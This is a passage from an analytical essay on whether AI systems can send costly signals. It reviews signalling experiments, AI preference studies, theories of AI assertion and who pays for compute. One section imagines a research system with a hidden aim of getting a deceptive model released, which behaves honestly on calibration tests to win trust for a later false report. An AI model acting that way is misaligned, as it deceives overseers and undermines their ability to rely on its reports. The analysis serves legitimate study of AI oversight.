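| Installment | X pays over time, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | X has paid and recovers the cost if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

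A large sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable than no cost did, and a large tied-hands cost also helped, though less. The rise for installment costs was small enough to be chance. A cost of 2 didn't help in any of the three groups. Ratings were slightly lower than for a free threat, but these differences could also be chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could see that X had chosen a low cost.

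Reducible costs were the only kind that helped at both levels, and Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to believe a threat when carrying it out gets the money back. But the wording may explain some of this. With a cost of 0, X pays nothing whatever it does in all four descriptions, yet the average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost. Reducible costs had the lowest rating at a cost of 0, and at a cost of 10 their rating was almost the same as that of tied hands.

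### Money and words

de Haan and colleagues tested the burned-money model on 220 students in Amsterdam. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a number between 0 and 10, sent a message that could be any number in the same range, and could burn up to 100 points. A receiver saw the message and the amount burned and chose an action. Different groups played with different conflicts of interest: the sender wanted the action to be 1, 2 or 4 above the true number.

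The senders much preferred words. When the conflict was smallest, the correlation between message and true number over the last 20 rounds was 0.92, compared with 0.22 between the amount burned and the true number. When the conflict was largest, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.33 for messages and 0.31 for burning. Receivers also gave words less attention as the conflict grew.

Senders burned money mostly when they had seen a high number. With the smallest conflict, 2% of those with a number below 2.5 burned anything, compared with 31% of those with a number above 7.5. With the largest conflict, the figures were 14% and 42%. The likely reason is that nearly everyone exaggerated, but no one could claim more than 10. A sender with a 9 who claimed 10 sounded the same as a sender with a 7 who did, and burning money was a way to stand out.

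Burning points partly worked as a signal of honesty. Among senders whose messages were above 9, those who burned more had exaggerated less, and receivers discounted their messages less. With the smallest conflict, each point burned went with 0.54 less exaggeration, and receivers raised their action by 0.52. With the largest conflict, the figures were 0.15 and 0.09, so receivers may have reacted too little, which would fit Quek's results. Senders with high numbers earned more on average when they burned something, though the difference was clear only with the largest conflict. Senders with low numbers earned less when they did so.

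The amounts burned were much smaller than full separation requires. With the smallest conflict, a sender with a 10 should burn 20 points, but nobody in that group burned more than 5 in the last 20 rounds. To check whether people hadn't understood how to use money to communicate, de Haan and colleagues ran an extra treatment with 40 of the students. For the first 20 rounds, these students couldn't send messages, and they did communicate by burning money, at about half the rate the theory predicts. Once they could send messages, they almost stopped burning money.

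Words worked better than the standard theory predicts. A model by Navin Kartik fitted the data best. In it, the speaker finds lying unpleasant, and more so the bigger the lie. This discomfort is a contingent cost that works even if the listener never catches the lie. *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap* describes another experiment with a similar result, in which about half of the players who didn't intend to cooperate didn't imitate the messages of those who did, even though messages were free. Charging for messages made cooperative players respond more strongly to a given pattern of messages, but they earned more when messages were free because more of them sent messages.

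### Costly promises

The sacrifices in these experiments were points or money. In the working paper *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) asked whether people trust a promise more if it took more work to send. He recruited 204 people online for a game in which a receiver starts with 16 tokens. She can split them evenly or pass control to a sender, which raises the total to 24. The sender then either splits the tokens evenly or keeps them all.

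Before the receiver decided, the sender could promise to split the tokens. The promise was always worded the same way, but to send it he had to move sliders on his screen to exact positions. The number of sliders was 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20, depending on the treatment, and 20 took about a minute. The receiver knew how many were required.

This game's payoffs match the second case above. A sender who keeps his promise gets 12 tokens if the receiver trusts him and 8 if she doesn't, so her trust is worth 4 to him. A sender who breaks it gets 24 instead of 8, so her trust is worth 16. Any effort large enough to deter promise-breakers would already have deterred promise-keepers, unless the keepers placed a high value on being trustworthy for its own sake. The effort was also too slight to deter many people. When Bradley asked what they would pay to skip the sliders, the median answer was zero.

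As Spence's condition would suggest, senders who had done more work were no more likely to keep their promises, but receivers trusted them more. Among the treatments that required some effort, each extra slider raised the rate of trust by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 12 points between 1 slider and 20. The effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Bradley included the treatment that required no effort.

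When Bradley asked receivers how likely senders were to keep their promises, the answers didn't differ significantly between the treatments. This counts against the explanation that receivers mistook effort for commitment. He suggests that they may have been considerate towards someone who had gone to some trouble, whether or not they expected to get their tokens back.

Bradley tested this idea with another 103 people, using promises that took either 1 slider or 8 to send. This time a random device sometimes made the sender's final choice, and the receiver knew when this would happen, so she could learn nothing from the sender's effort about what she would get. Receivers did not trust the higher-effort promises more in this situation, but they didn't when the sender kept control either. They didn't even trust senders who made a promise more than those who didn't, although promises normally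 increase trust in such games. Bradley suspects that the random device confused them. The finding that people reward effort without believing that it makes a promise more reliable therefore rests on a single experiment.

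## What it means for an AI system to bear a cost

The people in these experiments gave up money, points or a minute of their time. Nobody had to ask whether they could lose anything, because almost everyone would rather keep such things. When an AI research system gives up 800 units of its budget, the listener does have to ask. A sceptic might argue as follows:

- A cost works as a signal only if the speaker loses something it values.
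- An AI system values nothing, or at least owns nothing it could lose.
- Therefore, an AI system can't send a costly signal.

A spending decision can be informative even when the spender doesn't own the money. If an employee spends her department's budget on testing her own idea when she would have liked to spend it on something else, her manager can learn from her choice. She needs only control over the money and another use for it, and a company can give an AI system control over a budget too.

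The claim that AI systems value nothing is harder to assess, because "value" can mean several things. The sponsor in Lupia's model has a favourite policy and pays when he expects to gain more than he spends. Lupia doesn't have to assume anything about the sponsor's feelings. If valuing something means only that a speaker gives it weight when choosing, then signals do require it, but researchers can test whether AI systems do it. If it means caring or having feelings about something, AI systems may well value nothing, but the theory doesn't include this requirement. The sceptic's argument works only if there is a single sense of "value" in which signals require the speaker to value something and AI systems value nothing.

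### Four parts of bearing a cost

For a listener's purposes, a speaker bears a cost when it loses something that its own choices aim to keep or obtain. This definition has four parts:

- Loss: the speaker ends up with less of something, such as money, time or computing budget, than it would otherwise have had.
- Aim: the loss sets back something that the speaker's choices serve.
- Choice: the speaker could have avoided the loss by acting differently.
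- Persistence: the speaker lasts long enough to be worse off.

A printer that runs out of ink has lost something, but nothing it does is aimed at keeping ink. And if a company deducts 800 units from every system's budget whether or not the system reports success, the deduction can't show which systems were willing to give up units to make that report.

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) say that even a heat-seeking missile or a robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, because it keeps adjusting its behaviour until it reaches some state. They reserve "objective" for a goal that the system represents as a way the world should become, in a form it can reason with. A speaker that decides whether an accepted report is worth 800 units probably needs something closer to an objective, since it has to compare a loss now with a future result.

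A chess engine, a program that picks moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions it could reach, is a useful first test. Suppose it gives up its queen, its strongest piece, which players usually count as worth nine pawns. It could have made another move, and it will still be playing when the missing queen starts to matter. But if it has found a forced checkmate, the sacrifice helps it win, so it might seem that the engine hasn't borne a cost.

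The engineer who built an $800 prototype was in the same position. Anyone who willingly sends a costly signal expects a net gain, but the cost is still real because the sender will be worse off if that gain doesn't arrive. Likewise, if the engine's attack fails, its position will be worse by its own scoring. An opponent who sees a strong engine give up its queen should therefore suspect that the attack is good. She doesn't need to know whether the engine minds losing a queen to infer this, because she knows it is playing to win.

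The engine's aims are very narrow, though. Charging it for electricity or threatening to delete it after the game wouldn't change its moves, because neither affects its scores. So a loss that would alarm a person may not be a cost to a program.

A language model instance is one running copy of a model that handles one conversation or task. The instance ends when the conversation or task does, and it leaves no memory unless someone saves notes for later instances. Suppose an instance of the research system has 800 units left and is about to write its final report. If unspent units disappear when it finishes, giving them up costs it nothing, unless it aims to save units for their own sake. A day earlier, giving up the same 800 units would have meant running fewer experiments. The researchers would see it give up 800 units in both cases.

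An instance will be long gone by the time a penalty arrives six months later. But people care about what happens after they die, and a dying man who pledges his children's inheritance has put something at stake even though he won't see them lose it. Requiring the speaker to persist until the loss occurs is therefore too strict. The speaker must either last that long or already have an aim, when it chooses, that the loss would set back. An instance could meet this condition if it aims for the released model to be sound, but not if it aims only to finish its task.

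The size of a loss is harder to determine when an AI system has copies. Suppose 1,000 identical copies of the research system have 1,000 units each, and one copy spends 800. The loss is 80% if each copy aims to preserve its own budget, but only 0.08% if they all aim to preserve the combined million units.

How much this matters depends on how the value of a budget changes with its size. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a logarithmic curve often fitted models' stated preferences over quantities, such as numbers of lives. If budgets followed the same curve, the payment would matter about 2,000 times as much to a copy that valued only its own budget as to one that valued the copies' total budget. Similarly, a threat to delete one copy may matter very little to a system that aims only for some copy of itself to continue.

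### Whether the loss has to matter to someone

Some people would object that a chess engine bears no cost, however well its opponent can predict it. On their view, a loss is a cost only if it makes things worse for the speaker, so only a speaker with welfare can bear one. One common basis for welfare is sentience. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

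This view fits how people talk about sacrifice, and knowing that a speaker can suffer does help a listener. Nearly everyone who can feel pain tries to avoid it, whatever else they want, so the listener already knows something about the speaker's aims.

But it seems that observers can learn from a cost even if whoever bears it has no welfare. The government agency that paid $100 to make a proposal has no feelings of its own, but legislators could still learn from its payment. The agency's staff have feelings, but legislators don't need to know what those are, only that the agency avoids spending money for nothing. Green and Michel also see no reason why beliefs and plans must come with emotions or experiences. They think there could be entities that pursue objectives effectively without being capable of happiness or fear.

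Welfare isn't sufficient either. If a system would suffer when its claim turned out false, but this prospect didn't affect what it said, the suffering would give a listener no evidence about the claim. The system's welfare would matter a great deal to whether the company should impose the penalty at all, but that is a moral question about how to treat the system.

A less demanding position is that stable, goal-directed choice is enough for a system to bear a cost. If a system gives up one thing to get another at roughly the same rate in different settings, and is less willing to do so when it must give up more, a listener can use that rate to interpret what it gives up. This position fits the economic models best, and the definition above relies on it. Actual AI systems may still fail to meet this standard, because a system that gives up 800 units when asked one way and only 80 when asked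 another isn't stable in the required sense.

### Assertion and sanctions

Some philosophers of language instead hold that asserting something requires more than producing a sentence that describes the world. In Green and Michel's example, someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania commits herself to its truth. Others can accuse her of error if it is false, and of something worse if she lied.

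In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think sanctions are necessary because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. On their account, a language model that has learned only to predict text doesn't meet the first condition. Further training for correctness may fix this, but they argue that such models still can't be sanctioned.

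If they are right, the research system's report isn't an assertion unless it counts as someone else's. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their behalf, and Green and Michel develop this idea. They compare such a system to a tax official whose letter speaks for the state of Missouri. They also imagine police robots that patrol a German motorway, question drivers and decide whether to fine them. Such a robot could assert that a driver was speeding, or lie about it, because it would be speaking for a police department that had authorized it. Green and Michel don't require that anyone be able to punish the robot.

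Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, is credited with the idea that machines speak as proxies, and reportedly holds that people and organizations bear the ultimate responsibility for what the machines say. *Holding Large Language Models to Account* (2023) defends the opposing view that if models can make real scientific contributions, they can also be held responsible for their errors. That view would apply to an AI research system. But a system can be responsible for an error without losing anything because of it, and only an expected loss gives the system a reason to avoid the error.

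Some costly signals, such as a prototype or a queen sacrifice in chess, are not assertions. So even if Butlin and Viebahn are right, a sunk cost could still give a listener information. Their argument is a bigger problem for contingent costs. A penalty for a false claim is a sanction, so if nobody can sanction the research system, it can't bear that kind of cost.

Treating the system as a proxy doesn't help much either when it speaks for the company whose researchers read its report, because the company is then only making a commitment to itself. If an outside developer stands behind the report, the developer is the one with something to lose.

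### What training rewards and what a model pursues

Developers train many AI systems with rewards, but this doesn't by itself show that the systems have something to lose. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is the reward, but the model doesn't receive it as a worker receives a wage. The score need not appear in the text the model reads, and there may be no score at all once training is over. The reward's lasting effect is on how the model tends to behave.

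The same rewards can produce models with different aims. Suppose a developer rewards reports that human readers accept, and during training the readers accept every true report and no false ones. One model might come to aim at acceptance, another at truth, and a third might just learn to write in the style of accepted reports, without aiming at anything beyond the next few sentences. All three could earn the same reward in training, but only the first would have reason to pay a fee to report a success it knew was false.

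Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the language model. Mazeika and colleagues warn against mistaking this reward model for the language model's own values. So a company that promises a system 1,000 units of reward can't assume that the system will try to get them.

Training could also make a payment informative, even if the system doesn't aim to keep what it pays. Green and Michel give the example of a tree frog whose bright skin signals that it is toxic. The frog doesn't need to intend anything, because natural selection produced both the colour and the poison. Similarly, if training penalized a model whenever it paid to support a false claim, the model might end up paying to support only true ones. The sceptic would then be wrong that a signal always requires a speaker that loses something it values. But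 the listener would be relying on the training having worked, and on it generalizing to claims nobody could check during training.

### Points against pain

Keeling and colleagues tested whether language models would give up points to avoid a described pain. Each model was told to get as many points as possible and had to choose 1, 2 or 3, which would earn it that many points. Choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain. The intensity ranged from 1 to 10 in one set of prompts and from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in another. In a second experiment, choosing 2 would bring pleasure, and no choice would bring pain.

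Keeling and colleagues ran each version of the prompt 50 times on nine models. In a control version without pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 all 50 times. In the other versions, four of the nine made what they call a trade-off, in which most answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. On the numerical pain scale, each extra point of pain cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of choosing 3 by about 94%.

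The trade-offs were inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made them on both pain scales but on neither pleasure scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, which Keeling and colleagues think may result from safety measures. Command R+ was the only model that made trade-offs in all four conditions, but it went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". A listener using this pain as a cost would have found that it stopped working at the highest severity.

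These results show that a described penalty can change what a model chooses. They don't show that any model lost anything, because telling a model that it will feel pain doesn't cause pain, and the points couldn't buy anything. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that the models may represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it themselves. A listener could still rely on an imitation of pain avoidance if it were stable, but a model may imitate someone who avoids pain in one conversation and someone more willing to endure it in the next.

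The control also shows that the models pursued points because the prompt told them to, so it seems easy to give a model an aim for a short game. The research company could likewise tell its system to save its budget. The researchers would then have to know how strongly the system follows this instruction when it conflicts with the system's other aims.

### From choices to a scale of value

Mazeika and colleagues looked for broader preferences. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

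They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average value μx and a spread σx, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. If x has an average value 1 higher than y and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

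Mazeika and colleagues fitted numerical values to some of each model's choices, and these values predicted the held-back choices better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. This matters for costly signals because a listener who infers confidence from a payment assumes that the speaker weighs possible gains this way.

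Mazeika and colleagues used the same numbers to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The research company would need a similar exchange rate between units of budget and accepted reports to tell what a payment of 800 units meant.

For nearly all of these choices, the model had to answer a hypothetical question with a single letter. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. This suggests the values carry over to freer answers, but the models still only had to say what they would do.

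### Whether the preferences survive small changes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting numbers to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked whether making an outcome more attractive ever made a model choose it less often.

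On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences never went down. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%. The models could usually identify the better version of an outcome, choosing the more attractive one in 97.3% of direct comparisons. The inconsistency appeared when they compared each version with something else.

This is a strict test, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A sequence fails if the system chooses an improved version even one time fewer out of 20, but the overall trend was usually upwards. So a listener might be able to assume that a large cost weighs more with a system than a small one, but not that a system that pays 800 units would refuse to pay 900. The company needs that precision to set a fee that only a system with at least 90% confidence will pay.

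Reasoning before answering made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of three related models, rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, passing the 41.3% that the largest scored without reasoning. But GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. With reasoning on, scores also varied by subject, averaging 89% on questions about life and species but only 39% on questions about personal freedom. So a listener who finds a system consistent about one kind of trade can't assume it will be consistent about another.

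The models in *Incoherent Values?* responded to changes in what they were offered, but changes in format can also affect a model's answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports a test of models trained on different mixtures of opinions, which answered by giving the number of an option such as "Agree". When the options were reversed but the numbers stayed in place, the training usually seemed to have shifted the models' agreement in the opposite direction. The models may have learned to prefer certain numbers as well as certain opinions.

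*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of questions. So some sensitivity to format doesn't prove that a model has no values. Researchers can ask each question in both orders and average the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Averaging gives a fairer estimate, but it doesn't make a single choice more reliable, and a paid safety report may be a single choice.

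### Whether a preferred outcome changes behaviour

A model could rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this happens in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They estimated seven models' preferences among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, and the estimates correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. Each prompt said that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

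Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better writing than naming no outcome.

The models could write better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a line stressing the importance of performing well, the text won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. Text written when the sponsor would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against text written with no stated outcome, which shows that the models could respond to the stakes.

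This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that a model's stated preferences give it something to lose. If a model doesn't work harder for an outcome it prefers, threatening to take that outcome away may not make its reports more careful. The evidence also shows that one line in a prompt can increase a model's effort without putting anything new at stake for it.

The sponsor was fictional, however, and a model that recognized this had little reason to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, and they measured writing quality, whereas a costly signal depends on whether the model chooses to bear a cost. They describe related work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore affect whether a model chooses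 to bear a cost even if they don't affect its effort. But a listener would have to test that choice directly, because she couldn't infer it from a ranking.

### Whether the listener must already know the AI's values

A listener can interpret a speaker's loss only if she knows how much it matters to the speaker. But the research company wanted a costly signal because it didn't know what its system valued. If the company has to learn the system's values before it can interpret the signal, the method seems circular.

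Listeners rarely have to ask what counts as a cost to a human speaker because they already know a lot about what people have in common. Nearly everyone gets tired and wants to avoid pain, and money has so many uses that giving it up is a loss to almost anyone. No resource is known to play that role for language models.

The listener needs to know roughly how the system weighs the cost against having a true claim accepted and against having a false one accepted, but not everything else it values. Economists often infer such weights from people's choices, and the company could try to infer its system's weights the same way.

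It could use claims that both the company and the system can check. Suppose the system will pay up to 1,000 units to have a claim accepted when it knows the claim is true, and up to 200 when it knows the claim is false. These are the values called A and B earlier. If the company then charges 840 units for a report it can't check, the system should pay only if its confidence is at least

(840 − 200)/(1,000 − 200) = 80%.

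So the objection doesn't show that we can't learn from an AI system's costs. The company has used choices it could check to interpret one that it couldn't. But this works only if the system makes consistent choices and its values stay the same when the stakes change. The experiments above give reason to doubt that its choices are consistent. Even if they were, a hidden aim could make the second assumption false.

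Suppose the system wants the deceptive model released, and having a false report about that model accepted would be worth 700 units to it. The tests wouldn't reveal this, because accepting a false claim about a minor experiment doesn't get the model released. The system would then pay an 840-unit fee when it was only 47% confident, instead of 80%.

A system that understood the purpose of the tests could also mislead the company deliberately. It could refuse to pay for false claims in the tests, giving up small gains so that the company would trust its payment when the larger decision came. A swindler does much the same when he repays several small loans before asking for a big one. The company could make this harder by hiding which claims were tests, but it would still need evidence that the system couldn't identify them, which the system's payments can't provide.

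## Who pays when an AI system spends compute or takes risks

Even if an AI system had stable values, a listener could learn about them from a payment only if the system gave up something of its own, but at present people pay for nearly everything an AI system does.

### The price of one long answer

Suppose the research system writes 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, before it reports that its method works. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so the user would pay $1 for this answer. Developers charge for reasoning at the same rate as the final answer, as *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) explains for an earlier model.

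The same number of tokens would cost $2 on Claude Fable 5.2, a more capable model, and 2.5 cents on the small Claude Haiku 5.5. On Opus 5.5, a user who doesn't need the answer right away can pay half price. So a reader can't tell from the length of an answer alone what anyone paid for it.

The developer pays for the chips and electricity, and the list price doesn't show how much. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*), so the price of 50,000 output tokens fell from 30 cents to 6 cents. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less compute to run than its predecessor, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for its price cuts in September (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Woolf thinks competition also played a part. The July price cut did not make Luna's answers less likely to be true.

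Some users pay a flat fee instead of paying by the token. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) lists a basic Claude subscription at $20 a month, with limits on use. Until a subscriber reaches her limit, a long answer costs her nothing extra, and the developer pays to compute it.

The model doesn't pay for the compute it uses, and its weights are the same after the answer as before. It might give something up if it had to divide a fixed budget among its goals, but most systems don't work that way. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) builds a similar division into its economic model. A person consults an AI agent, and the cost of the conversation comes out of the person's payoff. The agent has preferences only about the conversation, whereas a human consultant might also want the project to succeed because it would look good on her résumé. The paper assumes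 this division rather than demonstrating it. The assumption does describe who pays, but it may not fit a research system that runs its own experiments for days.

Usually, the listener pays for the speaker's effort. When the company's researchers see 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the company has paid a dollar to generate them.

### Who decided to spend it

People often spend other people's money to make a point. Suppose a lobbyist gives a legislator a study supporting a policy, and the study cost his client $50,000. If the client approved the expense, the legislator can infer that the policy is worth at least that much to the client. She learns much less about the lobbyist, who might have presented any study the client was willing to fund.

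Sharing the cost weakens the signal in a way we can calculate. The engineer who could earn $1,000 in royalties from an $800 prototype had to be 80% confident to build it. If she pays only a share s of the cost c, and would earn G from a successful design, she builds when

p ≥ s × c/G.

If her employer reimburses 90% of the cost, she has only $80 at stake and will build the prototype if she is 8% confident. If the employer reimburses everything, she will build it with almost no confidence. The prototype still cost $800, but a firm can learn almost nothing from it about what she thinks. The firm may learn something about her employer's view if the employer looked at the design before agreeing to pay.

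With an AI system, what the spending can reveal depends on who chose how much the system would write.

Sometimes the user pays for the compute. Claude Opus 4.5 came with low, medium and high effort settings that control how many tokens it generates, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents at low effort and $1 at high effort, and a user thinks high effort raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 85%. If she chooses high effort, a correct answer must be worth at least $18 to her (90 cents divided by 0.05). Her choice might also show that she thinks the question is hard. But she chose before the system had written anything, so her choice can't depend on whether the answer turned out to be correct.

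Developers also choose how much reasoning their users get by default. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers and that its default effort setting is high. This suggests that Anthropic thinks long reasoning is worthwhile for its customers on average, but the default applies to good and bad answers alike. A developer that bills by the token also earns more when answers are longer, so it has a reason to set a high default even if the extra text helps little. If a developer charges a flat subscription, it pays for the extra text itself, so the same default is better evidence that it thinks long reasoning works.

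Finally, the model may decide how long to work, as Adi points out Opus 5 does by default. Only this arrangement lets the length depend on what the system has found out about the question. If the system stops writing once it is sure, a short answer could indicate confidence and a long one doubt. But at best that would make length an index rather than a costly signal, because the system loses nothing by carrying on.

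These arrangements can also overlap. For example, the developer may pick a default setting, the user may change it, and the model may then vary the length of its output within that setting. A reader needs at least to know the settings before inferring anything from a report's length.

### Who pays if the claim is false

If the system's report is wrong and the company releases a model that still deceives people, those people are harmed first. The company may then face lawsuits, lose customers and have to withdraw the model. If an outside developer supplied the research system, that developer may lose the contract and some of its reputation.

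The company might also stop using the system that wrote the report, but developers replace their models every year or so anyway. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2's release, as the earliest date Anthropic will retire it, and that date doesn't depend on whether the model's claims are true. Retirement could work as a contingent cost only if false claims brought it forward and the system aimed to avoid it.

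More ordinary failures cost the developer too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and announced a replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, only a week later. Woolf thinks it did so because the first model had performed badly. OpenAI bore the loss of any customers put off by GPT-6 Sol.

A developer also gives up revenue when it holds a model back. Suppose it finds in tests that a finished model sometimes exceeds its authorization, and decides not to release it. Unless the developer had some other reason, such as disappointing performance, outsiders can infer that it expected a release to do it more harm than the sales were worth. But this is evidence about the developer, since the model didn't make the decision and loses nothing from it unless it aimed to be released.

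### What a developer's money can show

It may not matter that the model loses nothing, because the developer knows the system better than any outsider does and has money and a reputation to lose. If the developer is willing to stake both on the system's reports, that may be a costly signal that the reports are credible.

I think this reply is partly right, because a developer can bear costs in the way the economic models require. But the payment shows the developer's judgement, not the system's, and that judgement is usually about the system's reports in general.

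Suppose an outside developer charges $500 for each safety report and promises to pay $10,000 if the report turns out to be wrong. Ignoring other costs and benefits, the developer makes money only if fewer than 5% of the reports are wrong, so a customer can infer that the developer expects an error rate below 5%.

But suppose the developer sells 1,000 reports, 980 on easy questions, where the system is wrong 1% of the time, and 20 on hard questions, where it is wrong half the time. The developer can expect to pay out roughly $200,000 for about 20 errors and take in $500,000. The promise is very profitable, even though each hard report is as likely to be wrong as right. The company's question about deception could well be one of the hard ones. The company could learn little about that report from the promise unless the developer priced the report separately, and to do that the developer would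 need to know how hard the question was.

And if customers never discover half of the errors, the developer can afford an error rate of almost 10%.

A developer's decision to release a model is also limited as evidence that the model is sound, because the developer weighs only the losses that fall on itself. Suppose it would gain $100 million by releasing a sound model and lose $900 million by releasing a deceptive one. It would then need to be 90% confident that the model is sound before releasing it. If a deceptive model would do $9 billion of harm in total, and the developer would bear only a tenth of this, someone who counted all the harm would want to be about 99% confident for the same gain. The release therefore shows only that the developer met its own 90% threshold.

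A developer's spending can be good evidence of how reliable it thinks its product is and how much it wants a customer's business. It is weaker evidence about a single new result, because when an AI research system reports that a method has worked, the developer may know no more about that method than the company using the system does.

### A letter that becomes cheaper to write

People can also use AI to make their own claims, which can weaken signals that used to depend on human effort. Immorlica and colleagues show how this can happen, using a game in which a professor recommends a student to an employer.

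The student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. Writing a strong letter reduces the professor's payoff by 4, and writing a weak one doesn't reduce it. He gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if she hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one.

If a strong letter always led to a job, the professor would write one for every student, since a typical student's job is worth 6 to him and the letter costs him 4. The employer would then lose by hiring, so she would stop. There is always an equilibrium in which she ignores the letters. In another, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones. Two thirds of strong letters are then about strong students, so the employer breaks even if she hires, and she does so after two thirds of these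 letters. A strong letter for a typical student is therefore worth 6 × 2/3 = 4 to the professor, which is what it costs him.

Now suppose an AI system helps with the writing and the cost falls to 1. If the employer kept hiring at the same rate, the professor would write strong letters for all his typical students. To prevent this, she has to hire so rarely that a strong letter for a typical student is worth only 1 to him, which means hiring after one strong letter in six. A strong student's chance of getting the job falls from 2/3 to 1/6. (The paper prints 1/3 for the first figure, but that is the chance that a student is both strong and hired.)

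The professor is worse off too, although his letters now take less effort to write. His average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. He would like to promise not to use the AI system, but the employer has no way to hold him to it.

By the same reasoning, for any cost c up to 6, the employer hires after a fraction c/6 of strong letters, and the professor's average payoff is c/3. He does best when c is about 6. That is just enough to stop him writing a strong letter for a typical student, so the employer can hire after every strong letter.

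Two thirds of strong letters are about strong students whether the cost is 4 or 1, so someone who checked only the letters' accuracy would find no change. But the employer can no longer act on them as often.

### Proving what is in one's mind

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) applies similar reasoning to everyday life. It defines a mental proof as an observable action that a person takes to certify something unobservable about their own mind, such as what they know or care about.

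One way effort can lend credibility is through costly signalling. Mental effort works well as a signal because each person has a limited amount of attention and can't expand it. Someone who spends an hour thinking about your problem can't give that hour to anything else. An AI system isn't limited in this way, since a developer can run another copy.

The other kind of proof is what computer scientists call proof of knowledge. A person shows that she knows something by doing what would be very hard without that knowledge, as students do in an exam. How much effort it takes her doesn't matter. The research system might be able to offer this kind of proof. Correctly predicting the results of experiments that the researchers had run but kept to themselves would be evidence that it understood the problem, even if the predictions took no effort.

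A sincere apology usually shows that the person understands what he did wrong and cares enough to have thought about it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher (2023), who found that people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar had no such effect.

When AI reduces the effort a task takes, completing the task can still signal skill. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort for a skilled person and 12 for an unskilled person, and success is worth 8 units to either of them. Only the skilled person will do it. If AI lets the unskilled person do it with 4 units as well, the signal disappears. If AI instead halves the effort for both, to 2 and 6, both will do the task for a reward of 8, but only the skilled person will do it for a reward of 5. The signal still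 works when less is at stake, but that is little help to a company deciding whether to release a model, because the stakes of that decision are high.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo also point out that losing a signal can be good, because signalling takes effort. Whether people are better off depends on what replaces the signal.

### What happened to job applications

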